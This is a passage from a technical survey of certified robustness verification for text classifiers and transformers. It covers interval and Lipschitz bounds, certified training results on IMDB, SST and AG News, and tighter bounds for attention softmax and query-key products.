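|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

For a linear score, the simplex is exact at a budget of one and becomes looser as the budget δ grows, because it allows the most damaging change to be applied δ times. Here, the box gives the better bound once the budget reaches three. Both regions contain every permitted text, so a verifier can compute both bounds and keep the tighter one.

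An affine function over a convex hull takes its smallest and largest values at vertices, and an activation function such as ReLU preserves their order, so Huang and colleagues don't need to construct the simplex. They pass each vertex through the first layer and record each unit's smallest and largest values. They then bound the later layers with ordinary interval propagation. The longest AG News text requires 722 evaluations of the first layer, regardless of the perturbation budget.

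The budget has no direct effect after that layer. One unit's lower bound may come from changing the third word and another's from changing the seventh, and the intervals allow both changes at once, even with a budget of one.

### How the embedding sets the size of the region

On images, an epsilon of 0.1 means the same change in brightness for every classifier, but the size of a text region depends on the network's word embeddings. The same list of synonyms can therefore produce regions of very different sizes in two networks.

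Huang and colleagues suspected that intervals failed on ordinary networks partly because the vertices of the simplex were far apart. They tested this by replacing GloVe vectors, a standard set learned from word co-occurrence, with counter-fitted vectors, which move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. With the new vectors, IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples, with the largest gain at a budget of one in a normally trained network, but clean accuracy fell slightly.

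Jia and colleagues use certified training to reshape the vectors. Their networks pass each GloVe vector through a learned linear map and a ReLU before the verifier forms the box. The map can pull substitutes together and can also rotate them so that an axis-aligned box fits them better. In the three-word example, a map that outputs x + y as a coordinate gives the first two words the same value and removes the false low score of 0.8.

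They compared the average width of the boxes before and after the map, relative to how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary. The map narrowed the boxes for 78.2% of words that had substitutes in a convolutional network trained with IBP, but for only 54.5% in the same architecture with ordinary training. When they removed the map, or formed the box before applying it, they could certify at most 52.2% of the development reviews in a task with two possible answers.

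### Insertions and deletions

Both regions assume that the text keeps its length and that each symbol keeps its position. Deleting "to" from "to the movie" breaks both assumptions. The first position changes from "to" to "the", the second from "the" to "movie", and the third disappears. A verifier could pad the end and add each word's right-hand neighbour to its substitution set, but the resulting box would also cover many word sequences that no single deletion can produce.

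Jia and colleagues left insertions and deletions for future work. In *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) found a way to handle them in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, after each word. The final state determines the prediction.

Their method, ARC, describes the permitted changes as rules, written in a language from their earlier paper *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*. Each rule has a condition for where it applies, a set of replacements and a limit on how many times it may apply. One rule might delete "to" or "the", and another might replace "movie" with "film" or "movies". If each rule may apply at most once, "to the movie" has three options for the deletion and three for the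 replacement, counting no change as an option, so there are nine versions.

Many altered versions of a text begin with the same words, so ARC computes the LSTM's state after those words only once. It groups states by how much of the original text they cover, how many words the altered text contains so far and how much of each budget they have used. For example, after the first two words of "to the movie" and exactly one deletion, the LSTM has read either "the" alone or "to" alone. ARC computes both states, encloses them in one box and continues with interval arithmetic.

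This solves the alignment problem because each box belongs to a stage in reading the text, not to a fixed position. ARC also counts the changes made so far, so it doesn't stretch the region the way the simplex does. It loses precision when it joins states. If a state coordinate lies between 1 and 2 in one group of versions and between 10 and 12 in another, the joined interval runs from 1 to 12 and includes values that neither group can produce.

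The number of LSTM updates grows linearly with the length of the text, with a factor that depends on the budgets. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni ran ARC on perturbation sets of up to about 10¹⁰ texts, and checking the whole test set took an average of 3.6 minutes on one GPU. They also extended the method to LSTMs that read in both directions and LSTMs that follow a sentence's grammatical tree. The calculation relies on reading words in sequence, so it cannot be applied directly to a transformer, in which each position uses information from all the others.

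### Counting edits with a Lipschitz bound

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A certificate for distance one must therefore cover every single edit anywhere in the text.

Intervals don't represent this specification well. If any character can appear at any position, the box at every position has to contain the whole alphabet. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) observe in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that the combined box then contains every text of the same length, even when only one edit is allowed.

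They also tried forming the box later in the network, after a pooling layer that reduces a text of any length to a fixed number of values. This accommodates insertions and deletions, but the verifier must first run every edited text through the earlier layers, and a single text can have up to 85,686 versions one edit away. In every test, the interval method took slightly longer than running all the versions through the complete network, which gives the exact answer. The method also works only for a single edit, because stretching the region no longer guarantees that it contains every text with two edits.

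LipsLev computes a Lipschitz constant G instead of using an input region. G limits how much one edit can change the margin. If the margin on the original text is g, then after k edits it is at least g − kG, and the prediction stays the same as long as this is positive.

Computing G layer by layer requires a distance that also applies after the characters have become vectors. LipsLev uses the ERP distance, which is the smallest total over all ways of aligning two sequences of vectors. Each matched pair adds the size of the difference between its vectors to the total, and each unmatched vector adds its own size. If each character is a one-hot vector and size is the largest absolute value of any entry, the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

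The embedding layer's constant is the size of the largest character vector (for an insertion or deletion) or the largest distance between two character vectors (for a replacement), whichever is larger. Each convolutional layer has a constant computed from the size of its filters, and the final layer also has a constant. The product of these constants is a valid G.

Suppose the three vectors from the box example form a small alphabet, the margin is the sum of x + y over all symbols in the text, minus a constant, and a vector's size is the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates. The vectors have sizes 1.2, 1.2 and 1.9, and no two are more than 0.9 apart, so G is 1.9. For a text with a margin of 4, LipsLev certifies two edits, since 4 − 2 × 1.9 is 0.2, which is positive.

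If this text contains only the first two symbols, it is actually robust to three edits. The most harmful edit in that case is a deletion, which lowers the margin by 1.2. The constant is larger because it has to hold for every text and limits both increases and decreases in the margin.

LipsLev computes the margin, and therefore the certificate, in one forward pass, which makes it four to seven orders of magnitude faster than the interval method or exhaustive checking. But the network's constant, G, is far too large in ordinary networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks normally on SST-2, a version of SST with two classes, and found that G ranged from 129 to 2,850 depending on the measure of size. The method certified nothing for these networks. They therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Their networks had one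 convolutional layer, and the best one for AG News had a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in limits of this kind, still describes the method as a first step for text. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that text needed a new distance because the usual ones compare lists of numbers of equal length. *AdaptDel* (2025) also certifies predictions against a given number of edits, but it uses a form of randomized smoothing that classifies copies of the text with random deletions.

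### Tokens that don't match words or characters

Most modern transformers read tokens, which are often whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens before the network looks up their embeddings. A single typo can turn one token into three and shift the position of every token after it. A budget of one character can therefore allow changes to several tokens, and replacing a character can lengthen the token sequence, as an insertion would.

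Word substitutions have the same problem if a synonym splits into a different number of tokens. A verifier can still use the box if it restricts each substitution set to words with the same number of tokens as the original, but the certificate then doesn't cover the excluded words.

A Lipschitz bound would need a constant for the tokeniser that limits how far one character edit can move the sequence of token vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list finding such a constant as an open problem. Feeding characters directly to a transformer avoids the tokeniser, but they note that such models perform poorly on character-level tasks. Transformers also have no finite Lipschitz constant in general, so even with a constant for the tokeniser, the network would still need its own bound.

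### When a ball replaces the words

Many verifiers use an embedding ball instead of substitution sets. The ball contains every vector within distance epsilon of the original embedding. When epsilon limits each coordinate separately, the ball is a box with sides of equal length, as it is for images. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) lists nine earlier text verifiers that give deterministic guarantees. Four of them use balls, including the two that verify transformers.

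In the three-word example, the original word is again (1.0, 0.2), and the prediction now holds as long as x + y is above 0.5.

| Region | Substitutes inside | Lowest score | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three words themselves | 2 | 1.2 | yes |
| Box around the three words | 2 | 0.8 | yes |
| Ball, epsilon 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| Ball, epsilon 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | no |

The proof for the smaller ball is valid and covers infinitely many vectors, but neither substitute is among them. The larger ball contains both substitutes, but its proof fails because of vectors near (0.6, −0.2), where there is no word.

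*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) explains that robustness over a ball implies robustness to every word inside it, but the reverse is generally false. A small cluster of misclassified vectors that match no word can keep the ball too small to include the words of interest. The paper adds that many embeddings place "good" close to "bad", so a larger ball may also require the same prediction for words that should change it.

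A ball covers every word in a substitution set if its radius reaches the furthest substitute. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni used such balls to compare ARC with POPQORN, an LSTM verifier that accepts only balls. On a normally trained network and 100 test sentences with up to three synonyms, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC certified 5%, so better bounds can make up for a larger starting region. However, POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence, while ARC took 0.17 seconds.

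It is harder to check which inputs a region contains when one vector represents a whole sentence. With word embeddings, a program can list every vocabulary word inside a region. No such list exists for sentences, and an embedding usually cannot be turned back into text. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between vectors and sentences the embedding gap. In their experiments, smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer of the reworded test sentences.

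They got better results on both counts by generating altered versions of a sentence, embedding them and enclosing the vectors in a box, which they could also rotate for a closer fit. A proof for that box covers the versions used to build it. It covers another rewording only if that rewording's vector also lies inside the box, which someone has to check for each new sentence.

Certified radii in embedding space are also hard to compare between networks. Doubling every embedding and halving the weights of an affine first layer doubles the certified radius without changing any predictions. The radius is informative only when reported with a list of the words whose embeddings lie within it.

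## Training text classifiers with interval bounds

In 2019, two groups brought certified training from images to text. Jia and colleagues certified whole film reviews in which every word could change at once. Huang and colleagues worked on shorter texts with a few synonym swaps or typos, where they could often check every variant. Both groups minimised a mix of the ordinary loss and a worst-case loss from interval bounds, as in image training, and increased the weight on the worst-case loss during training.

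### Networks and data

Jia and colleagues used two tasks. For IMDB, the network labels a film review as positive or negative. For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence in each pair.

Their simplest network is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. It averages the vectors of all the words in a text and passes the average through a small ReLU network. Two other IMDB networks put a convolutional layer or a bidirectional LSTM before the averaging step. For SNLI, they also trained a decomposable attention model, which compares the words of one sentence with those of the other. LSTM gates and attention multiply uncertain quantities, so they need their own interval rules.

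They also deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary that has substitution sets. Otherwise a network's predictions could be certified as robust because they relied on words that the attacker isn't allowed to change.

Huang and colleagues used the SST film sentences and AG News. Their networks had a single convolutional layer followed by averaging and one to three fully connected layers. They trained for a budget of three substitutions and used the simplex instead of Jia and colleagues' box.

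### Certifying every combination of synonyms

The table gives attack accuracy, then certified accuracy, for the networks that Jia and colleagues trained. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which keeps 60 altered versions of a text and repeatedly changes and recombines them. Data augmentation adds four random variants of each text to the training data.

| Task and network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Interval training |
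|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The IMDB figures come from 1,000 random test reviews. With interval training, the convolutional network has certificates for 742 of them and classifies 750 correctly under attack, so only 8 are undecided. With data augmentation, the same network has certificates for 3 and classifies 352 correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy on these reviews could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Training on more random variants, up to 64 per review, still left its accuracy under attack far below that of the network with interval training.

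On SNLI, accuracy under attack was only 3 to 7 points lower with data augmentation than with interval training. SNLI sentences are short, so random variants probably cover more of the perturbation set than they do for a review of several hundred words. Interval bounds could still certify almost no robustness for the networks trained with augmentation.

Interval training lowered the clean accuracy of the convolutional IMDB network from 89% to 81%, and that of the SNLI bag-of-words model from 83% to 79%. The interval-trained IMDB network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, which is below the ordinary network's 89% on unseen reviews. Making the network wider or deeper didn't help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

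When the attack fooled an ordinary network, it sometimes had to change many words, 15 in one example. Against the interval-trained network, it either succeeded after a couple of changes or failed. Most of its successes were on reviews that the interval-trained network had been unsure about before any words were changed. That network had given the right class more than 70% probability in only 14% of the reviews on which the attack succeeded, compared with 92% for the ordinary network.

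Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over 3 hours. An epoch of interval training took two to four times as long as an ordinary one.

The LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy of the three IMDB networks, and Jia and colleagues suspect that its intervals widen over the long chain of updates. To see whether interval training prevents an LSTM from remembering anything, they trained one on a toy task. It had to report whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace all the words in between with any others. It reached 100% certified accuracy, so an LSTM trained this way can remember a word. But the sequences were at most ten words long, so the result is only weak evidence about movie reviews, which are much longer.

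Growing the region gradually also helped on text. Each box starts as a single point at the original word and expands to its full size. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy on the development reviews from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM and from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network. Oddly, the LSTM reached 62.0% when the worst-case loss also had its full weight from the start, so the gradual schedule seems less essential for text than for images.

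### Mapping the words before drawing the box

Training with interval bounds does not work if the verifier draws its boxes around the original GloVe vectors. Training cannot move those vectors, so it cannot shrink the boxes. It can only adjust the layers above, and many useful adjustments to those layers do not improve the bounds that interval arithmetic computes.

In the previous section's example, the words (1.0, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.6) have the same sum, so a network that depends only on the sum gives both words the same output. But a box around the two original vectors gives that sum an interval 0.8 wide, and the loss then penalises the network for a sensitivity it doesn't have.

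The learned map of Jia and colleagues avoids this penalty because the verifier draws the box around the map's outputs. Training on the worst-case loss can then push the map toward directions in which synonyms have similar values. The verifier evaluates the map up to nine times per position, once for each candidate word, but it doesn't need to evaluate combinations of words because the map processes each word separately.

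With the map, the convolutional network reached 72.5% certified accuracy on the development reviews, compared with at most 52.2% without it. A classifier that gave every review the same label would score close to the lower figure, because it would be perfectly robust and right about half the time. The map alone isn't enough, since the ordinary network in the table above also had one and its certified accuracy was 0.1%. The gain came from training the map and the rest of the network together on the interval loss.

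Huang and colleagues could train word-level networks on fixed GloVe vectors probably because their method evaluates the first convolution at every vertex of the simplex before it computes any interval bounds. Differences between synonyms can then cancel inside each weighted sum, so the convolution can replace the map. Their task was also easier, with short sentences and a budget of three.

### Checking every variant

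The budgets were small enough for Huang and colleagues to run every permitted variant through the network. This exhaustive search gives the true robust accuracy, which they compared with accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose the substitutions that should damage the prediction most. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip and accuracy under exhaustive search, with a budget of three for SST and two for AG News.

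| Data and changes | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training | Interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 |
| SST, synonyms | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |
| AG News, typos | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 |

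Adversarial training scored 74.9% on SST against typos chosen by the HotFlip attack, the highest of the defences, but only 25.8% under exhaustive search. For about half of the test sentences, HotFlip therefore missed a variant that the network misclassified. The network had trained on HotFlip's examples and had become robust mainly to those. In one variant that HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" flips the prediction from negative to positive. Interval training scored 73.1% on both tests, though its clean accuracy was 5.6 points lower than that of ordinary training.

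The advantage of interval training over adversarial training depends on the number of variants. With synonyms, an SST sentence has at most 5,136 variants, and interval training beat adversarial training by only 1.9 points under exhaustive search while losing 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Someone with that specification might reasonably prefer adversarial training followed by an exhaustive check. With typos, a sentence can have 1.4 million variants, and the advantage grows to 47 points.

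For the interval-trained networks, certified accuracy was close to the accuracy found by exhaustive search. The interval check also certified a sizeable share of SST sentences at perturbation budgets of up to six, where exhaustive search over typos was no longer feasible.

All these networks are shallow. Huang and colleagues expected deeper networks to have higher clean accuracy but looser bounds, and therefore lower certified accuracy.

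### What the embeddings contribute

Huang and colleagues gained up to 33.2% in verified examples by switching from GloVe to counter-fitted word vectors, which bring synonyms closer together. They kept the vectors fixed during training and didn't change the bounds or the training loss, so the gain came entirely from the embedding.

Accuracy under exhaustive search also rose, so the new vectors made the networks more robust as well as making their robustness easier to prove. The vectors also improved both measures for networks with interval training, so the gains from the vectors and the training partly add up.

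The counter-fitted vectors were trained partly on synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and Huang and colleagues took their substitution sets from the same database. The certificates are valid for those sets, but the vectors had in effect been fitted to the permitted substitutions, so the improvement may be smaller for synonyms from another source.

The interval loss has an effect separate from that of better word vectors. With GloVe vectors fixed, it raised accuracy under exhaustive search from 69.8% to 76.5% for synonym substitutions in SST. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the two effects can't be separated because the interval loss also trains the map that reshapes the vectors. They used counter-fitted vectors only to choose the substitutes, and their classifiers took GloVe vectors as input.

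### Linear bounds without hand-written rules

Linear bounds were slower to reach text because researchers had to derive them separately for each architecture. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted two tools that compute these bounds, one for convolutional networks and one for recurrent ones, to verify networks rather than train them. The linear bounds give a radius in embedding space within which the prediction cannot change, and a tree search over word substitutions gives an upper limit on how large such a radius can be.

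Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated the derivation of linear bounds. Their library, auto_LiRPA, treats a network as a graph of elementary operations, each with its own rule for computing these bounds. It works backwards from the output, much as deep learning software does to compute gradients. When several later operations use the same value, the library adds up their coefficients before continuing, so opposing effects can cancel. The graph can describe a recurrent network or a transformer as easily as a stack of layers. The bounds are differentiable, so they can be used as a training loss, and Xu and colleagues report state-of-the-art certified training for several complicated architectures, including a transformer.

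They also found a better way to handle a budget. Once the verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin, each word contributes a separate amount to it. Let oᵢ be the contribution of the original word at position i and rᵢ the lowest contribution among its substitutes. The lowest total D(i, j) for the first i words with at most j substitutions is the smaller of

D(i − 1, j) + oᵢ and D(i − 1, j − 1) + rᵢ.

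Filling in a table of these values gives the exact minimum of the linear bound over all permitted texts. In the five-word example from the previous section, this gives the true worst drop of 0.8 at a budget of two, compared with 1.0 for the simplex and 1.2 for the box. The gain comes entirely from the bounds, with no change to the embedding, although the linear bound may still be loose.

### Limiting sensitivity instead of propagating intervals

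Interval training becomes impractical when the attacker can insert and delete characters, because each training step would have to run every variant through the first layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore trained with the Lipschitz limit described earlier. The table gives their one-edit results for the network with the highest Lipschitz-certified accuracy on each dataset.

| Data | Clean | Exhaustive search | Certified, intervals | Certified, Lipschitz |
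|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 |

The Lipschitz bound falls 23 points short of true robustness on AG News and 36 points short on IMDB. Interval bounds do much better on IMDB, even though the network was not trained for them. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in a long text.

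The limit also makes the classifiers less accurate. On SST-2 validation data, the same architecture reached 63% to 67% accuracy when trained with the limit, compared with 86% to 89% with ordinary training. Replacing the strict limit with a penalty in the loss did not help. The strongest penalty produced a certified accuracy of 55.7%, which a classifier could match on that data by always giving the same answer.

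Two more recent methods penalise the network's derivatives. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compute a matrix M whose entry Mᵢⱼ is at least as large as the effect of input j on output i, per unit of change, anywhere in the input domain. If each input j changes by dⱼ, output i can then change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|dⱼ|.

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the sum of the entries of M. On IMDB, a bidirectional LSTM trained this way took 25 seconds per epoch and reached 89.6% clean accuracy, while interval training took almost five minutes per epoch and reached 77.6%.

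Bouri and Saoud also claim a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above interval training, but both figures are accuracies under one attack, a particle swarm search. The same LSTM scored 76.8% under another attack. The inequality could in principle yield certificates, but they measured only clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Their results are good evidence that the penalty makes attacks harder, but don't prove that the model is robust to variants that no attack tried.

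*S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) adds a penalty on second derivatives, which measure how quickly the network's sensitivity changes. Its guarantee adds a second-order term to the sum above. This term can't make the guarantee tighter, because M already limits the first derivatives over the whole domain and the term is never negative. For the LSTM, *S-GBT* computes the penalty only at the last step in each direction, so the penalty alone doesn't limit the effect of substitutions elsewhere in the text. Any improvement must therefore come from how the penalty changes the network during training.

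Even that improvement is uncertain. The main result is a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions on ten topics, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. The 90.7% is again accuracy under the swarm attack, measured only on texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 63.3%, so it classifies about 57% of all texts correctly both before and after the attack. The 67.3% is copied from the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts only as a random sample. If that figure covers all the texts in the sample, the 2025 method is ahead by about ten percentage points.

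## Bounding attention and pretrained transformers

The text classifiers in the previous section have few layers, but most current text models are transformers. A transformer multiplies uncertain quantities by one another, which affine layers and ReLUs never do, and converts scores into weights that sum to 1. Both operations need new bounding rules, and plain interval arithmetic bounds their combination poorly.

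### What attention computes

A transformer keeps one vector for each token and updates all of them in every layer. In the attention step, each position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives position j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, ..., sₙ into positive weights,

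aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + ... + exp(sₙ)),

and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values, a₁v₁ + ... + aₙvₙ. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, side by side. It adds their outputs to the original vectors, normalises them and passes each position through a small feed-forward network.

An affine layer multiplies its input only by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies pairs of terms that both depend on the input, first queries by keys and then softmax weights by values.

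### Interval rules for products and softmax

If q lies between l_q and u_q, and k lies between l_k and u_k, the product qk reaches its minimum and maximum at corners of the rectangle formed by these ranges. The interval rule therefore computes the four corner products and keeps the smallest and largest. For q from −1 to 2 and k from −3 to 1, the corner products are 3, −1, −6 and 2, so qk lies between −6 and 3. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) lists this rule as a fallback for bounding attention scores.

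The rule is exact when the two factors vary independently, but a token's own query and key are computed from the same vector. If both equal x and x lies between −1 and 1, the rule bounds their product between −1 and 1, although x² lies between 0 and 1.

For the softmax, a weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Its lower limit therefore combines its own lowest score with everyone else's highest. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, write the limits as

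lowest aⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − lⱼ))

highest aⱼ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(lᵢ − uⱼ)),

where l and u are the limits on the scores and i runs over the other positions.

These limits are exact for each weight separately, but the verifier loses precision when it combines them. Suppose a position attends to two others with fixed values of 10 and 9, and each score lies between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.119 and 0.881. Multiplying these limits by the values and adding the results bounds the output between 2.26 and 16.74, although a weighted average of 10 and 9 must lie between 9 and 10. Because the second weight is 1 minus the first, a₁, the output equals 9 + a₁, which lies between 9.12 and 9.88.

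The interval is 19 times too wide because its lower limit gives both positions a weight of 0.119 and leaves three quarters of the attention unassigned. The error grows with the values, even if the difference between them stays the same. With values of 1,010 and 1,009, the true range would still be 0.76 wide, but the interval would be more than 1,500 wide.

Measuring the values from a common reference point removes most of this error. Because the weights sum to 1, the output equals 9.5 + 0.5a₁ − 0.5a₂, and applying the interval rule to this expression gives the exact range, 9.12 to 9.88. With more than two positions, this method still reduces the error, but the range is no longer exact.

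### Tighter bounds on the softmax

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) and *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presented two early transformer verifiers that used linear bounds for the softmax. According to Wei and colleagues, only the 2021 verifier enforced the rule that the attention weights sum to 1.

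Both verifiers treated the softmax as a chain of simpler functions. They bounded each exponential, and then the reciprocal of the sum, with a chord above and a tangent below. Each pair of lines adds error. Wei and colleagues instead keep the curves through the whole chain and draw a single tangent at the end. They do this for the decomposition into exponentials and a reciprocal, and for a second one that first takes the logarithm of the weight.

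Their formulas can be applied to the two scores between −1 and 1. When the scores are equal, the true weight is 0.5, and the bounds at that point are:

| Bound on the weight | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant limits | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Straight lines at each step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal curves | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curves from the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is looser here than the constant bound. In Wei and colleagues' synthetic tests, it was at least ten times looser for positions that received little attention.

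The better bounds helped much more on images than on text. Wei and colleagues trained three attention networks on MNIST with PGD images and tried to certify 500 test images at an epsilon of 6/256. For the medium network, the certified share rose from 11.0% with linear bounds to 46.0% with the best new bound. For a transformer trained on SST-2 sentences, with a clean accuracy of 74%, it rose only from 26.4% to 28.2% at the largest perturbation and did not change at the smallest. The softmax evidently did not limit the proofs for that network.

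#### Solving the softmax exactly

A verifier usually needs the smallest possible weighted sum of the attention weights, with coefficients that come from the rest of the network, rather than the weights themselves. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi show how to compute this minimum exactly from the score intervals.

Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the weighted average towards that position's value. The average therefore only rises or only falls as that score increases, so it reaches its minimum with every score at the top or bottom of its interval. At the minimum, the positions with the smallest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. Once the values are sorted, only the cut-off between these two groups is unknown. For K positions this leaves K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ, and sorting takes most of the time.

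Adding a third position with value 0 to the example shows the gain:

| Method, for values 10, 9 and 0 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.20 | 14.95 |
| Intervals with weights that sum to 1 | 1.98 | 9.22 |
| Exact over the score intervals | 2.02 | 8.90 |

The largest output needs high scores for both 10 and 9. Raising only the score of 10 gives 8.83.

No sound method can give a tighter bound than this one using only the coefficients and the score intervals. The remaining looseness comes from treating the scores as independent of each other and of the values. When a word changes, its key and value change together, so the input that makes its value lowest may also reduce the attention it receives.

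### Planes for a product

To keep track of how scores depend on the input, a verifier needs linear bounds for the product of a query entry q and a key entry k. Both q − l_q and u_k − k are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (q − l_q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0 gives

qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k.

The right-hand side is a plane above the curved surface qk. In the same way, (q − l_q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 gives a plane below it,

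qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k.

The 2020 verifier uses this pair for every product. But the other two corners of the rectangle give an equally valid pair,

qk ≤ l_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·l_k

qk ≥ u_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·u_k.

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the two upper planes for their product are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, the first plane gives 3, and the second gives −1. At q = −1 and k = 1, the planes' values are swapped, so neither plane is always tighter.

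Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two pairs in a method called BuFFeT. The lower of the two upper planes, U₁ and U₂, is the best upper bound at each point, and it can be written with a ReLU:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

The verifier can already relax a ReLU by replacing it with a lower line of slope α between 0 and 1. This turns the bound into (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a weighted average of the two planes. Setting α = 0 gives U₁, the 2020 bound, and setting α = 1 gives U₂. A gradient search can then choose α separately for each product, as α-CROWN does for each ReLU.

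A blend of the two planes can give a tighter upper bound than either plane alone. Suppose q = x and k = −x, with x between −1 and 1. The product is −x², which is never above 0, but the planes become 1 + 2x and 1 − 2x, and each reaches 3. An equal blend gives 1 everywhere, which only matches the interval rule. The example also shows that fixed planes can be worse than intervals.

BuFFeT also has a quick version that uses a heuristic to pick one plane. It compares u with −l, where u and l are the largest and smallest values of U₁ − U₂. Liu and colleagues give a formula for u and l that uses the intervals for q and k. If these are the same intervals that define the planes, u and −l both equal the area of the rectangle, (u_q − l_q)(u_k − l_k), so they always tie. The gains reported for this version may therefore depend on how the code breaks ties or on ranges that it computes differently.

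#### The 1,400 tasks

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on ten sentiment classifiers, five trained on SST and five on Yelp reviews. Eight were transformers with one to six layers and 512 hidden units. The other two were TinyBERT, a four-layer model distilled from the pretrained BERT. In each of 140 tasks per model, the verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify, where the radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates of one word's embedding.

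BuFFeT was hardly better than the 2020 method with one layer. With six layers, its quick version certified radii up to 1.8 times as large, and the version with gradient search up to 3.6 times as large. For TinyBERT, the radii were up to about 2.7 times as large. The improvement grows with depth, probably because each extra layer adds more products whose bounds can be tightened.

| Model (SST) | 2020 method | BuFFeT, quick | BuFFeT, gradient search |
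|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

The search has many slopes to set because a 20-token text in a 512-unit layer has 20 × 20 × 512, or about 205,000, products of a query entry and a key entry. The search starts from random slopes, and in one Yelp case it needed about 600 steps to match the 2020 method's margin. In another, where the 2020 method failed, the search reached a positive margin after about 800 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the 2020 method's slopes instead. Starting there and keeping the best result found would also prevent the search from ending up worse than the 2020 method, as it did in one task.

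### Zonotopes

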